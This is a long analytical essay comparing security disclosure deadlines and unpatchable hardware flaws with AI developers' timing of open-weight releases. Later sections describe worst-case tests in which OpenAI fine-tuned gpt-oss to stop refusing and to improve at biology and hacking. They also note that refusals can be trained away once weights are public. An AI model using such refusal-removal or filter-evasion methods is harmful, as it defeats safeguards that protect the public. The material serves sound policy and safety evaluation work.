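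The two functions call for windows of different lengths. A finder wants the shortest deadline the vendor will still meet in order to discipline it, but to protect users she wants to keep the details quiet until they have installed the fix. She can also apply pressure without giving up any of the users' head start over attackers. CyberScoop, a security news site, observed that Project Zero's early notices, which omit the technical details, could bring more public pressure on unfixed flaws.

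Disclosure deadlines put pressure on vendors because the finder and the vendor are separate parties with different interests. The finder can publish without the vendor's consent, and the vendor would rather she didn't. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* lets the two agree to publish early and allows a three-day grace period when attackers are already using the flaw, but the vendor cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely by asking for more time.

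A developer holding back its own weights discovers the dangerous capability in its own tests, owns the model, and alone decides when to publish. Publication is a penalty for a software vendor, but this developer already plans to publish. Suppose it gives itself ninety days to make the model's safeguards harder to remove, and by day ninety the work has failed. It can publish anyway, in which case other people suffer most of the consequences, or it can postpone, which means the date was never binding.

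The economics differ for the same reason. In Arora and colleagues' model, a vendor patches too late because it bears only part of its users' losses. Commey similarly describes a private laboratory that weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears itself. But this incentive can lead the laboratory to publish weights too soon if open weights would win it customers, or never to publish them if hosted access earns more. A fixed publication date would keep users from being denied the benefits of open weights, but it would not prevent a dangerous release that came too soon.

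In 2019, outside pressure gave OpenAI a reason to publish GPT-2 sooner, but no reason to repair anything first. Gokaslan, who replicated the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that OpenAI had delayed for several months, while the delay in software disclosure is often only about a month. His replication weakened the reason for waiting, much as it weakens the case for keeping a software flaw secret when someone else finds it.

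Announcing a release date for model weights can put some of the same pressure on vendors as a disclosure deadline. If a developer tells browser makers that it will publish the weights of a capable hacking model on 1 March, they have a strong reason to find and fix their flaws by then. But the developer, unlike someone reporting a specific flaw, has not told them where the flaws are, so the warning is of limited use to a vendor that cannot get the model early.

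*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes another option, an outside clearinghouse that would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities from whoever finds them, through voluntary or mandatory reporting, and pass the important reports to people who can respond. This would again separate the finder, the coordinator and the defender. The stated aim is to give governments, developers and others as long a head start as possible. The clearinghouse could apply pressure by publicising a capability, but threatening to publish the weights would defeat its purpose.

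Ordinary disclosure deadlines fit one AI case well. If an outside researcher finds a way around a hosted model's filters, she can report it to the provider and publish after ninety days. The provider can repair the filters, and wants to do so before she publishes to avoid embarrassment. The comparison holds here because someone other than the researcher controls the flawed service and no weights are being released.

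### When the capability acts on software

When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, the most prominent worry about language models was disinformation. With recent models it is more often hacking, and the comparison looks much better there because the targets are programs, which vendors can patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for hacking, the important decision about timing has moved from the finder of a flaw to the laboratory that built the model.

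Ordinary disclosure works if adversaries don't already know of the flaw, the vendor patches it before they find it, and most users install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an exploit. AI systems that find flaws easily and turn patches into exploits within hours threaten all three conditions. Keeping a flaw secret then protects nobody, because an attacker with the same model can find it too.

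The laboratory can still give defenders a head start by controlling who has the newest model. If both sides get it on the same day, both work faster, but the attacker still has less to do. He needs to find a flaw and write an exploit, whereas the defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If the defender gets the model first, she can do much of this while the attacker still has the previous one. Landolt and colleagues describe the change as replacing an information gap with a capability gap, because defenders are ahead through having a better tool rather than through knowing about a particular flaw in advance. In the game they use to study the choice, early access for defenders usually beats both immediate public release and withholding the model from everyone.

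This is a good answer to Shevlane and Dafoe as far as hacking is concerned, because effective solutions exist and vendors can already distribute them. A single decision by a laboratory can also cover thousands of undiscovered flaws, which no finder could do by setting deadlines on individual reports. Catalogues of real attacks show no general speeding up so far, so the evidence does not yet support the claim that ordinary disclosure has broken down. The argument does not depend on that claim, because a head start would be useful even if ordinary disclosure still worked as before.

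The comparison's main weakness is its assumption that attackers stay a generation behind until the laboratory releases the weights. Commey's model instead allows for adversaries getting a substitute during the window, whatever release date the laboratory has announced. A better AI model also does little to make hospitals and households install patches sooner.

The argument restores the head start that defenders get from a disclosure deadline, but it does not restore the discipline the deadline imposes. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory weighs its own costs of delay and may choose a shorter window than would be best for society. They leave the problem of aligning the laboratory's choice with society's interest to future work. Their case also covers only one of a general-purpose model's capabilities, since patching a browser does not protect against propaganda or pathogens.

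## What does waiting achieve when a security flaw cannot be patched?

Some security flaws are part of the design of a lock, a chip or a radio standard, and can be fully fixed only by replacing the product. A researcher who finds one still has to choose a publication date, even though no vendor can patch the flaw before then. These cases resemble the release of model weights more closely than ordinary software flaws do, because a developer often cannot remove a model's dangerous capability either.

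### A key to the whole building

In 2002 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, showed that anyone with the key to one office could make a key that opens every office in the building. Many offices and apartment blocks use locks that open with either the tenant's own key or a master key. A tenant can file blank keys to test guesses about the master key one notch at a time, because the lock opens when a guess is right. Blaze (2003) reports in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* that this takes a metal file, fewer than ten blanks and usually fewer than fifty tries. He knew of no complete remedy except replacing the locks with ones that have no master key.

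The preprint of Blaze's *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002) is dated 15 September, and he warned the public four months later, on 16 January 2003. In between, he says, he quietly circulated the details to locksmiths, police and security researchers. The details were not kept strictly secret, since a public archive of cryptography research received the paper on 23 October. He decided to warn everyone because he had some evidence that the details were already spreading in the criminal underground.

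Blaze's *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003) describes the letters he received from angry locksmiths after the New York Times reported the attack. Most of the locksmiths complained both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. The method was indeed old. Robert Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, told a security mailing list that anyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keying knew it. At a convention in Las Vegas, he and others had worked out the hotel's master key from four or five floor keys. Blaze had heard that the industry had known about the method for more than half a century without warning its customers.

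Publishing the attack did not fix any locks, but it gave building managers a reason to consider alternatives. They could keep individual keys in a locked cabinet and do without a master key, or give each department its own master key so that a copied key would open fewer doors. Some existing lock designs resisted the attack completely. Blaze blamed their poor sales on customers not knowing the risk.

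### Two chips and two courts

Radboud University Nijmegen in the Netherlands has twice had to go to court to defend its researchers' plans to publish a flaw in a chip. It won the first case and lost the second.

The first concerned the MIFARE Classic, a chip used in transport cards and building passes around the world. In a notice reproduced by djtechnocrat (2008), the researchers explained that they could recover the chip's secret keys fairly easily. The danger was greatest where every card and reader in a building shared one key. The manufacturer, NXP, had built the encryption into the chip, so it could not update cards already in use.

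Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) told the Dutch government and NXP about the flaw in March 2008 and held back the details to give them time to act. In June it sent NXP the finished paper, which it expected to publish in October. NXP went to court in July. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, the university had offered to let an arbitrator settle the publication date, but NXP declined.

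DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) reported NXP's complaint that publication in October would leave it too little time to take extra security measures. Tech Monitor quotes NXP executive Christophe Duverne as saying that a software company can respond to a hack with an immediate patch, whereas publishing the chip's algorithm would not benefit society and might encourage criminals. The difference he described is a real weakness in applying software customs to hardware.

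On 18 July the court in Arnhem ruled for the university. According to *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, by the digital rights group EDRi, the court found that a ban would have violated the researchers' freedom of expression, which a court may restrict only when a pressing social need has been convincingly demonstrated. The judge also attributed any damage to NXP's production of a flawed chip, not to the paper. That is a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't show whether another six months of secrecy would have made a transport company's ticket gates safer.

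The researchers published in October, seven months after their first warning. NXP had introduced a stronger chip, MIFARE Plus, earlier that year to help customers move to better security. But in July one of its managers was still saying that the company would develop migration plans. NXP expected some customers to need months to change their systems and others years. Keeping the secret until the slowest had finished would have been difficult, because Karsten Nohl, an outside researcher, had been working to break the same algorithm since the previous year.

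The university's second case concerned Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys. The engine will not start unless the chip answers a coded challenge from the car. Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham found three ways to copy the chip. They told the manufacturer, EM Microelectronic, in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013.

Two of the attacks relied on poor settings, such as unlocked memory and keys that were easy to guess. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) explains that manufacturers could prevent both by configuring the chips properly, and that owners could block one themselves with a suitable card reader. The third attack exploited the cipher, and stopping it would require a complete redesign. It was also the hardest to carry out, because a thief would have to record two exchanges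 between the car and its real key, then run specialised hardware for up to two days.

Volkswagen, whose cars used the chip, learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013 and sued in London. On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted a preliminary injunction (The IPKat, *Can you Tango with a Megamos?*, 2013). He accepted that the researchers were not to blame for Volkswagen's late discovery, but thought they should have agreed to wait longer. He dismissed their "mantra of 'responsible disclosure'" as self-justification. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson criticised the judgment in a paper quoted by barnoldlaw (2013).

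Carolina and Paterson replied that he had overlooked the fixed publication date, an essential part of the practice. They said researchers typically allowed six weeks for software and six months for hardware, so nine months was generous. They were right about the custom, but it is not evidence that anyone can replace the chips in millions of cars in six months.

A better argument against the injunction is that criminals had other ways to learn the cipher. The researchers had extracted it from the software of a locksmith's tool that sold for about €1,000, and a laboratory could have recovered it from the chip for about €50,000. Local police had told the researchers that thieves were sometimes taking cars in ways nobody could explain, probably with electronic diagnostic devices. The injunction against three academics could not stop other people from studying the same tool. The judge considered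 the danger of publication, but he was also influenced by how the researchers had obtained the cipher, since he thought the tool's maker had misappropriated a trade secret.

The order covered key sections of the paper, but Verdult, Garcia and Ege withdrew all of it. In its place they posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the text, so that they could later prove what they had written. The conference's organiser, USENIX, published *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* in August 2015, two years late and 33 months after EM had first heard of the flaws. Verdult and Garcia understood that the industry had by then taken measures against the two attacks on badly configured chips, but the cipher still needed replacing. Car owners had meanwhile gone without the paper's advice on protecting themselves, even though that advice dealt with an attack that was not in dispute.

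### Workarounds for processors and radios

In January 2018 the public learned of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the design of computer processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. A malicious program could use traces of this to read data it should not have had access to. Jann Horn of Project Zero had reported the flaws to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. They could not redesign the processors already in use, so the flaws were kept secret for seven months, instead of Project Zero's usual ninety days, while the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services prepared software workarounds.

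The workaround for Meltdown was effective, though it slowed some computers. The workarounds for Spectre gave only partial protection. The companies had agreed to publish on 9 January but did so on 3 January, because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to Linux and begun to work out the reason. Developers of some smaller operating systems had heard about the flaws late or not at all, and had nothing ready for their users. Later processors included hardware changes.

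The Dutch security company Midnight Blue waited longer to publish the flaws it found in TETRA, a radio standard that police forces and the operators of railways and power grids use. It reported them to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021 and went public in July 2023, about nineteen months later. TEA1, one of the standard's encryption methods, reduced an 80-bit key to 32 bits, few enough for an ordinary computer to try every possible key. Radio makers could fix some of the other flaws with new firmware, but users of TEA1 had to switch to another encryption method or add a separate layer of encryption.

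During those nineteen months the centre helped warn manufacturers and users privately, and ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard, revised it. Publication then alerted operators who had not been warned privately. It also let other cryptographers examine ciphers that the industry had kept secret since the 1990s.

### Who benefits from a long secret?

These delays gave people time to do smaller jobs, such as correcting a chip's settings, writing a workaround, revising a standard or preparing a better product for sale, but not to replace all the exposed products. It would have been unreasonable to wait for that, since many people keep a car for ten years or more and the locks in a building may last much longer. Even the smaller jobs could start only once the people responsible knew about the flaw. Volkswagen missed the first six months of the Megamos delay because the researchers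 had told only the chip's manufacturer.

The argument for keeping such a flaw secret for years is that the people at risk cannot do anything about it. A tenant cannot change the building's locks, and few drivers will scrap a car because its key has a weak chip. If only a few criminals know the method, publishing it exposes these people to many more and does little to help them. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly object that telling users of a danger and letting them decide for themselves hardly empowers them when they have no good solution to choose. According to Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, the prevailing opinion in the lock trade was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face.

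But secrecy also keeps people buying the flawed product. Blaze points out that customers spent more than fifty years buying vulnerable locks while stronger designs disappeared from the market. Verdult and Garcia estimate that a better chip would add at most a dollar to the cost of a key for a car that may sell for over $50,000. A manufacturer has little reason to spend that dollar if its customers don't know what they would get for it. So publication mostly benefits future buyers, while present owners bear most of the added risk.

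How much weight each of these groups deserves depends largely on how many attackers already know the method. A great many attackers probably knew how to defeat master-keyed locks, and the police had reason to suspect that car thieves had methods of their own. Years of complete secrecy are hard to defend in such cases. The argument for secrecy is stronger when attackers do not know the method and the owners have no workaround.

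A researcher can reduce the conflict by publishing the warning before the method. Radboud's researchers announced the weakness in the MIFARE chip in March 2008, which gave operators a reason to stop ordering the chip, and withheld the details until October. But attackers also learn from a warning where to look. Verdult and colleagues observe that once someone uncovers the workings of a secret algorithm, the first published attack often follows within weeks. The details may therefore come out well before the researcher intended.

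### What a list of car models cannot do for a language model

The Megamos paper lists the car models that had used the chip. Blaze could tell building managers to ask a locksmith whether their locks were part of a master-keyed system. In each of the five cases, the flaw affected an identifiable set of products, and the number of exposed products falls as people replace them.

Nobody can draw up a similar table for a general-purpose model, because people can find new harmful uses for it after its release. The precedent is more useful when a specific capability threatens specific systems, such as industrial controllers too old to update. During a closed period, their operators could disconnect some controllers from the internet and order replacements for others, much as card operators could after the MIFARE warning. But these measures help only against dangers identified early enough to act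 on.

The car researchers could also separate the information owners needed from the equipment a thief would want. They published a full description of the attacks, along with software that owners could use to lock their chips, but withheld the firmware they had used to imitate a car key. An AI developer can make the same separation only until it publishes the weights.

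## How long have developers held back weights, and what ended the wait?

In 2019 OpenAI took almost nine months to publish the largest version of GPT-2, and it explained its reasons at each step. Most later waits have been shorter, and developers have explained them less fully. Some developers said they needed time for safety tests, but others were still training the model or had a product to sell.

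| Model and developer | First announced or offered | Public hosted access before the weights | Weights published | Reason given for the wait | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019 | None; research partners only | 5 November 2019 | Fear of deceptive or abusive text | Last step of a staged plan |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | None | 23 July 2024 | No wait | |
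| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | None | 20 January 2025 | No wait | |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 31 March 2025 | None | 5 August 2025 | First a research advance, then safety tests | OpenAI finished its tests |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | 11 days | 27 July 2026 | None known | Not known |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral AI) | 6 October 2026 | 23 days | 29 October 2026 | Partner tests and further training | A date announced at the start |

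### GPT-2, step by step

GPT-2 continued whatever passage a user typed in. It came in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights). On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest, with 124 million, and held back the others because it feared misuse. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months.

OpenAI released the second size, with 355 million parameters, in early May, along with a large sample of text from all four versions so that researchers could work on detecting such text. It listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish something similar, and what misuse it could see. It did not say what level of any of these would stop the next release. The 774-million version followed on 20 August and the largest on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

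The public could not use the largest version in the meantime, but OpenAI shared it with outside researchers. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), many of them at OpenAI, describe that research in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist ideologies and found that it could produce propaganda for them. A team at the University of Oregon looked for bias in the model's output, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked on text from fine-tuned versions. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people how credible they found the model's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of ten, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91.

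OpenAI published the largest model in November partly because it had scored only slightly higher in the Cornell research than the previous one. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions already released. Its detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which OpenAI considered too inaccurate to rely on alone. It hoped that publishing the weights would help others build better detectors.

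The argument from the Cornell scores has a weakness because it counts only the last step. That step raised credibility by 0.19 points, but the two steps after May raised it by 0.84 in total. Each release became the baseline for the next, and a developer that compares only neighbouring sizes may never find an increase large enough to make it stop. The Middlebury study was also a reason against release because it had shown that misuse was possible, but OpenAI gave more weight to the lack of evidence that anybody was attempting it. That was a reasonable judgment about a model that often lost coherence after a few paragraphs, but it didn't follow from any rule OpenAI had announced beforehand.

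By November the delay was also doing little to keep the capability from anyone. In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them held back too. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish his own version, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. But the two Brown University students published theirs on 22 August, so for the last 75 days of the delay anyone could download a model of the same size and similar quality. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August. It said it had kept to its original plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release, which may have been worth doing.

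### Two postponements in one summer

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 31 March that one would come within months. On 10 June he said it would not arrive that month, because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed longer. On 11 July, a few days before the new release date, he postponed it again without setting another date. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August as gpt-oss, in two sizes.

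Only the second postponement was for safety, and it lasted 25 days. Counting from the first announcement gives 127 days, about five times as long as the delay OpenAI attributed to safety. The model had no public hosted version during those 25 days, so OpenAI could not learn from what customers tried to do with it. OpenAI relied on its own tests, which included fine-tuning the model to try to make it as dangerous as possible. It published the results with the weights, so outsiders can see how it used at least some of the time.

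Moonshot's eleven-day delay in releasing Kimi K3's weights is much harder to interpret. Commey mentions K3 as an example of a "staged or compute-intensive release", in which people gain effective access only once they have both the weights and the machines to run them. That description does not explain why Moonshot waited. The company may have wanted to watch how people used the model, sell hosted access while it was the only supplier, or finish preparing the files. K3 shows that a developer can host a model first and release its weights soon afterwards, but without a known explanation from Moonshot, it is not a precedent for delaying a release on safety grounds.

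### Mistral's three weeks

The French company Mistral AI came closer to a defender-first window with Mistral Large 4. It released the model through a public API on 6 October 2026 and announced that the weights would follow that month. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral would monitor the public API and automatically block malicious requests, especially for hacking. A second, private API was meant to let leading cybersecurity companies and state authorities test the model's hacking abilities in more depth.

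The private testers got a less restricted version, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*. That was sensible, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses their requests, and users can train the refusals away once they have the weights. The testers used the model on Mistral's servers, so they had no copy of the weights to leak.

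But Mistral was also waiting to finish the model. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete, and quoted Mistral as saying that the reinforcement learning behind the preview was "still in flight". Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good answers. Some of the delay would therefore have happened even without safety concerns, and Mistral has not said how much of it was due to each reason.

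Most news reports gave 27 October as the release date, but the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral does not seem to have explained the two extra days, and it may not have considered itself late. Its announcement, reproduced in Linternaute's *Le Chonk* (2026), promised the weights only for the "end of October", and news.at concluded that the company had kept its word.

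The published model was an upgrade of the preview. Mistral credited tests with governments and corporate users for helping to improve its performance, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. Better performance may make it less safe to release a model built to find security flaws. Mistral accepts that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. The company reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but that figure describes the model before anyone has modified it. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told reporters that once the model is out "it's impossible to contain access".

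A longer wait would have achieved less if attackers could already download comparable models. By Mistral's own account, open Chinese models already ranked above Large 4 on a general index of ability from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, so an attacker could have downloaded a model with better general ability on 6 October. Hacking may be an exception, because Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, claimed that Large 4 beat the Chinese models in some areas, including cybersecurity.

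Mistral's most striking comparison is less informative. It reported that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero. ITPro noted that the closed models scored so low because they refused to do parts of the work. The scores therefore reflect the companies' restrictions more than the models' abilities. They also suggest why some defenders want open weights, since proving that a flaw is real often requires attacking it, and a hosted model may refuse to help.

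Mistral's timetable resembles a disclosure deadline in that the company named a date before its partners had finished testing and published close to that date. But Mistral had asked its partners mainly to find out what the model could do. Three weeks may be enough for that, though it is very little time for hospitals or utilities to install whatever patches the testing led to.

### Same-day releases, a leak and a commercial delay

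Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, the day it announced the model. It had already tested the model, including in a study of whether the model helped 62 Meta employees with hacking tasks. A same-day release can therefore follow careful testing, but the developer can't see how the public uses the model while it can still withhold the weights.

DeepSeek also released the weights of R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, the same day it offered the model as a hosted service. Two months earlier, it had put an earlier, related model called R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site without publishing the weights. DeepSeek could watch how people used that preview, but it was a different model, so their use of it was at best a guide to how they would use R1.

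Meta had been more cautious with the first LLaMA, in February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, and about a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta lost control of the weights because the approved researchers had their own copies. This is the only wait described here that ended against the developer's wishes.

The longest of these waits was commercial. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 2 to its customers in August 2024 and published the weights just over a year later, in August 2025. Musk had said that xAI would open each model once its successor was fully out, which protects the product the company is currently selling. Grok 3 had been available for about six months when the Grok 2 weights came out, so xAI still had room to choose the date under this rule. xAI did not present the delay as time for defensive work, although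 a year is long enough to do a great deal of it.

Delaying a release for commercial reasons can still reduce risk. If a model has been on sale for a year, its developer has seen many kinds of abuse, and other models have probably overtaken it, so publishing the weights adds less to what attackers can do. But the developer will wait only as long as the model is worth more to it with the weights kept private. If a model sells badly, the developer may release the weights immediately, however dangerous the model is.

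None of these developers is known to have waited for outside defenders to report that they had finished repairs. OpenAI's waits ended when it completed its own plan or tests, Mistral's when a date arrived, and xAI's when it replaced the product. Testing gave OpenAI and Mistral a chance to find a reason to stop, which is valuable even if neither found one.

### Waiting for evidence

A developer could instead widen access when the evidence supports it, rather than on a set date. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, proposes choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step and using what the company learns there to decide on the next. The company, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, had just released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

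The steps might include monitored access through an API, fine-tuning on the company's servers, and access for vetted defenders. Before widening access, the company asks whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. The world's readiness can change even if the model doesn't. If organisations patch their systems and learn to catch attacks in progress, weights that were too dangerous to publish one year may be acceptable the next.

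Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges a difficulty with this. Defenders prepare by working with capable models, but each group that gets access adds people who could misuse them. Moving slowly does not solve the problem, because models improve so quickly that defenders who spend a year studying one may be preparing for obsolete attacks. The company therefore wants the steps to be careful but fast, although these requirements will sometimes conflict.

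For Inkling, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. It also considered whether features such as image and sound handling would make a harmful capability easier to use, since a model can add danger without being the most capable one available.

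This comparison has the same weakness as OpenAI's with GPT-2, except that here every developer's releases raise the baseline. Once one company publishes a somewhat more capable model, the next can truthfully say that its own model adds little. Inkling was also an easy case, because by the company's own account it was not among the most capable models. A harder case would be a model that customers are impatient to have and that is clearly better at hacking than any model already available to download.

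In such a case, a rule based on evidence has a clear advantage over a fixed date, because it doesn't commit the developer to publishing before the results are in. But the developer also judges the evidence, and may be tempted to read an ambiguous result as permission to publish. A developer would be easier to hold to the rule if it said before testing which results would keep the weights closed.

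### Thirty days for the US government

The American government chose a fixed limit. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Classified tests would measure each model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

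A participating developer gives the government access for up to thirty days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get early access partly to make critical infrastructure more secure. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, except that the government gets access first. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government ninety days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

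The order's thirty days come before trusted partners receive the model, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If the government receives a model on 1 March and uses the whole period, the partners get it on 31 March. The order therefore limits how long the government can look at the model alone, but it does not set the length of the defender-first window that follows, when the partners have the model before everyone else. The order also creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate patches, but the thirty days do not depend on whether anyone has patched anything.

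The order does not mention open weights. It defines a covered model by its hacking ability, so a model whose developer intends to publish the weights could qualify, and the developer could submit it for review. Review is voluntary for all developers, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Those terms plainly cover publishing weights.

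The framework the agencies then wrote may be narrower. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed in August that it was final. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) said on 5 August that open-weight models made by American companies were reportedly exempt, and that the White House had no plans to publish the document. A Japanese report of 10 August, クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), also described open-weight models as outside the review. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check how the exemption was worded or justified.

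If the reports are right, the exemption for open models comes from the framework, not the order, and it is hard to defend on security grounds. The government would review models that a developer can still withdraw but skip open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Even if open models are less capable than closed ones, the framework already excludes any model below the hacking threshold, so the exemption affects only open models that are dangerous enough to be covered.

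The government was already influencing releases before the framework existed. In late June, OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose names it shared with the authorities. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected broader availability within weeks. Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but wrote on X that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", TechCentral reported.

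On 12 June the US government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for all users. Two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. Anthropic could not have cut off access to the models if it had already published their weights.

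## What can a developer learn or change about the model before publishing it?

A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights can watch how customers use it. Customers make requests that testers didn't plan for, and the results may reveal abilities the tests missed. The developer also sees attempts at misuse, including how people reword a request after a filter blocks it. If it offers fine-tuning on its own servers, it may learn how some customers want to change the model. This information helps the developer run a hosted service, but it is less useful for predicting what people will do with the weights.

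### Why a quiet hosted period proves little

The people a developer most needs to learn about have good reasons to avoid its hosted service. Someone who plans to break into hospital networks would leave a record there and might lose their account. If the developer has announced that the weights will follow within weeks, as Mistral did, that person can wait for them and run the model privately.

A customer can also do less with a hosted model than with his own copy. The provider's filters are on, and the model still refuses some requests. The provider may notice an account that tries the same attack hundreds of times. Even a provider that sells fine-tuning learns little about how the model behaves after the training an attacker would choose, because it can reject training data it finds suspicious.

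A developer learns much more from seeing serious misuse during the hosted period than from seeing none. If hosted use led to one severe attack every five years on average, about 95% of three-month periods would pass without one. Even ten years without an attack would only show what people do under supervision, which ends when the developer publishes the weights.

### Testing the worst case

Testing can reveal some of what hosted use does not. In a worst-case test, the developer trains its own model to be as good as possible at something harmful, as an attacker might, then measures the result. Reports on earlier open models mostly gave the share of unsafe requests that the finished model refused, a figure that applies only until an attacker removes the refusals.

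*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it held back for safety tests in 2025. OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build an equally good one from scratch. This attacker belongs to the middle group that Shevlane and Dafoe expected to gain most from publication.

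OpenAI first produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused and kept its general ability. It then trained one version further in biology, with access to the web, and another in hacking. It compared both with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below "High" on its scale of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For biology, OpenAI also tested three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what gpt-oss would add to what people could already download.

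The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. It was worse than expert biologists at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In other tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web search.

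Training the model to hack achieved very little. OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a program to find hidden text. Scores on a harder professional set rose so little that the increase could be due to chance. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Many failures had little to do with security, because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches.

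An attacker could make up for some of this by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises if it had 367 attempts at each. Making hundreds of attempts on a live network would risk discovery, but an attacker could search open-source code on his own machine without that risk.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the harmful training. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

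### How much the gpt-oss test can support

OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated what they could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. That error is on the cautious side, but OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete and included no real undiscovered software flaws, and that they gave the model only basic tools. An attacker with better tools might get more out of the same weights.

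Testing a model trained to comply can also be a poor way to measure danger. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that some of these models still refuse certain requests and most are hard to steer. A tester who mistakes a leftover refusal for inability will underestimate what the model can do. This mistake was less likely in OpenAI's hacking tests, because even the original gpt-oss never refused in them.

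The hacking result is also likely to go out of date, because so many failures came from general clumsiness, which developers have been working hard to reduce for commercial reasons. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic was reporting by April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. OpenAI's method can still be used to test a new model, but gpt-oss's poor result doesn't show that the new model will do as badly. Better tools may also make gpt-oss itself more capable, and OpenAI can no longer withhold it.

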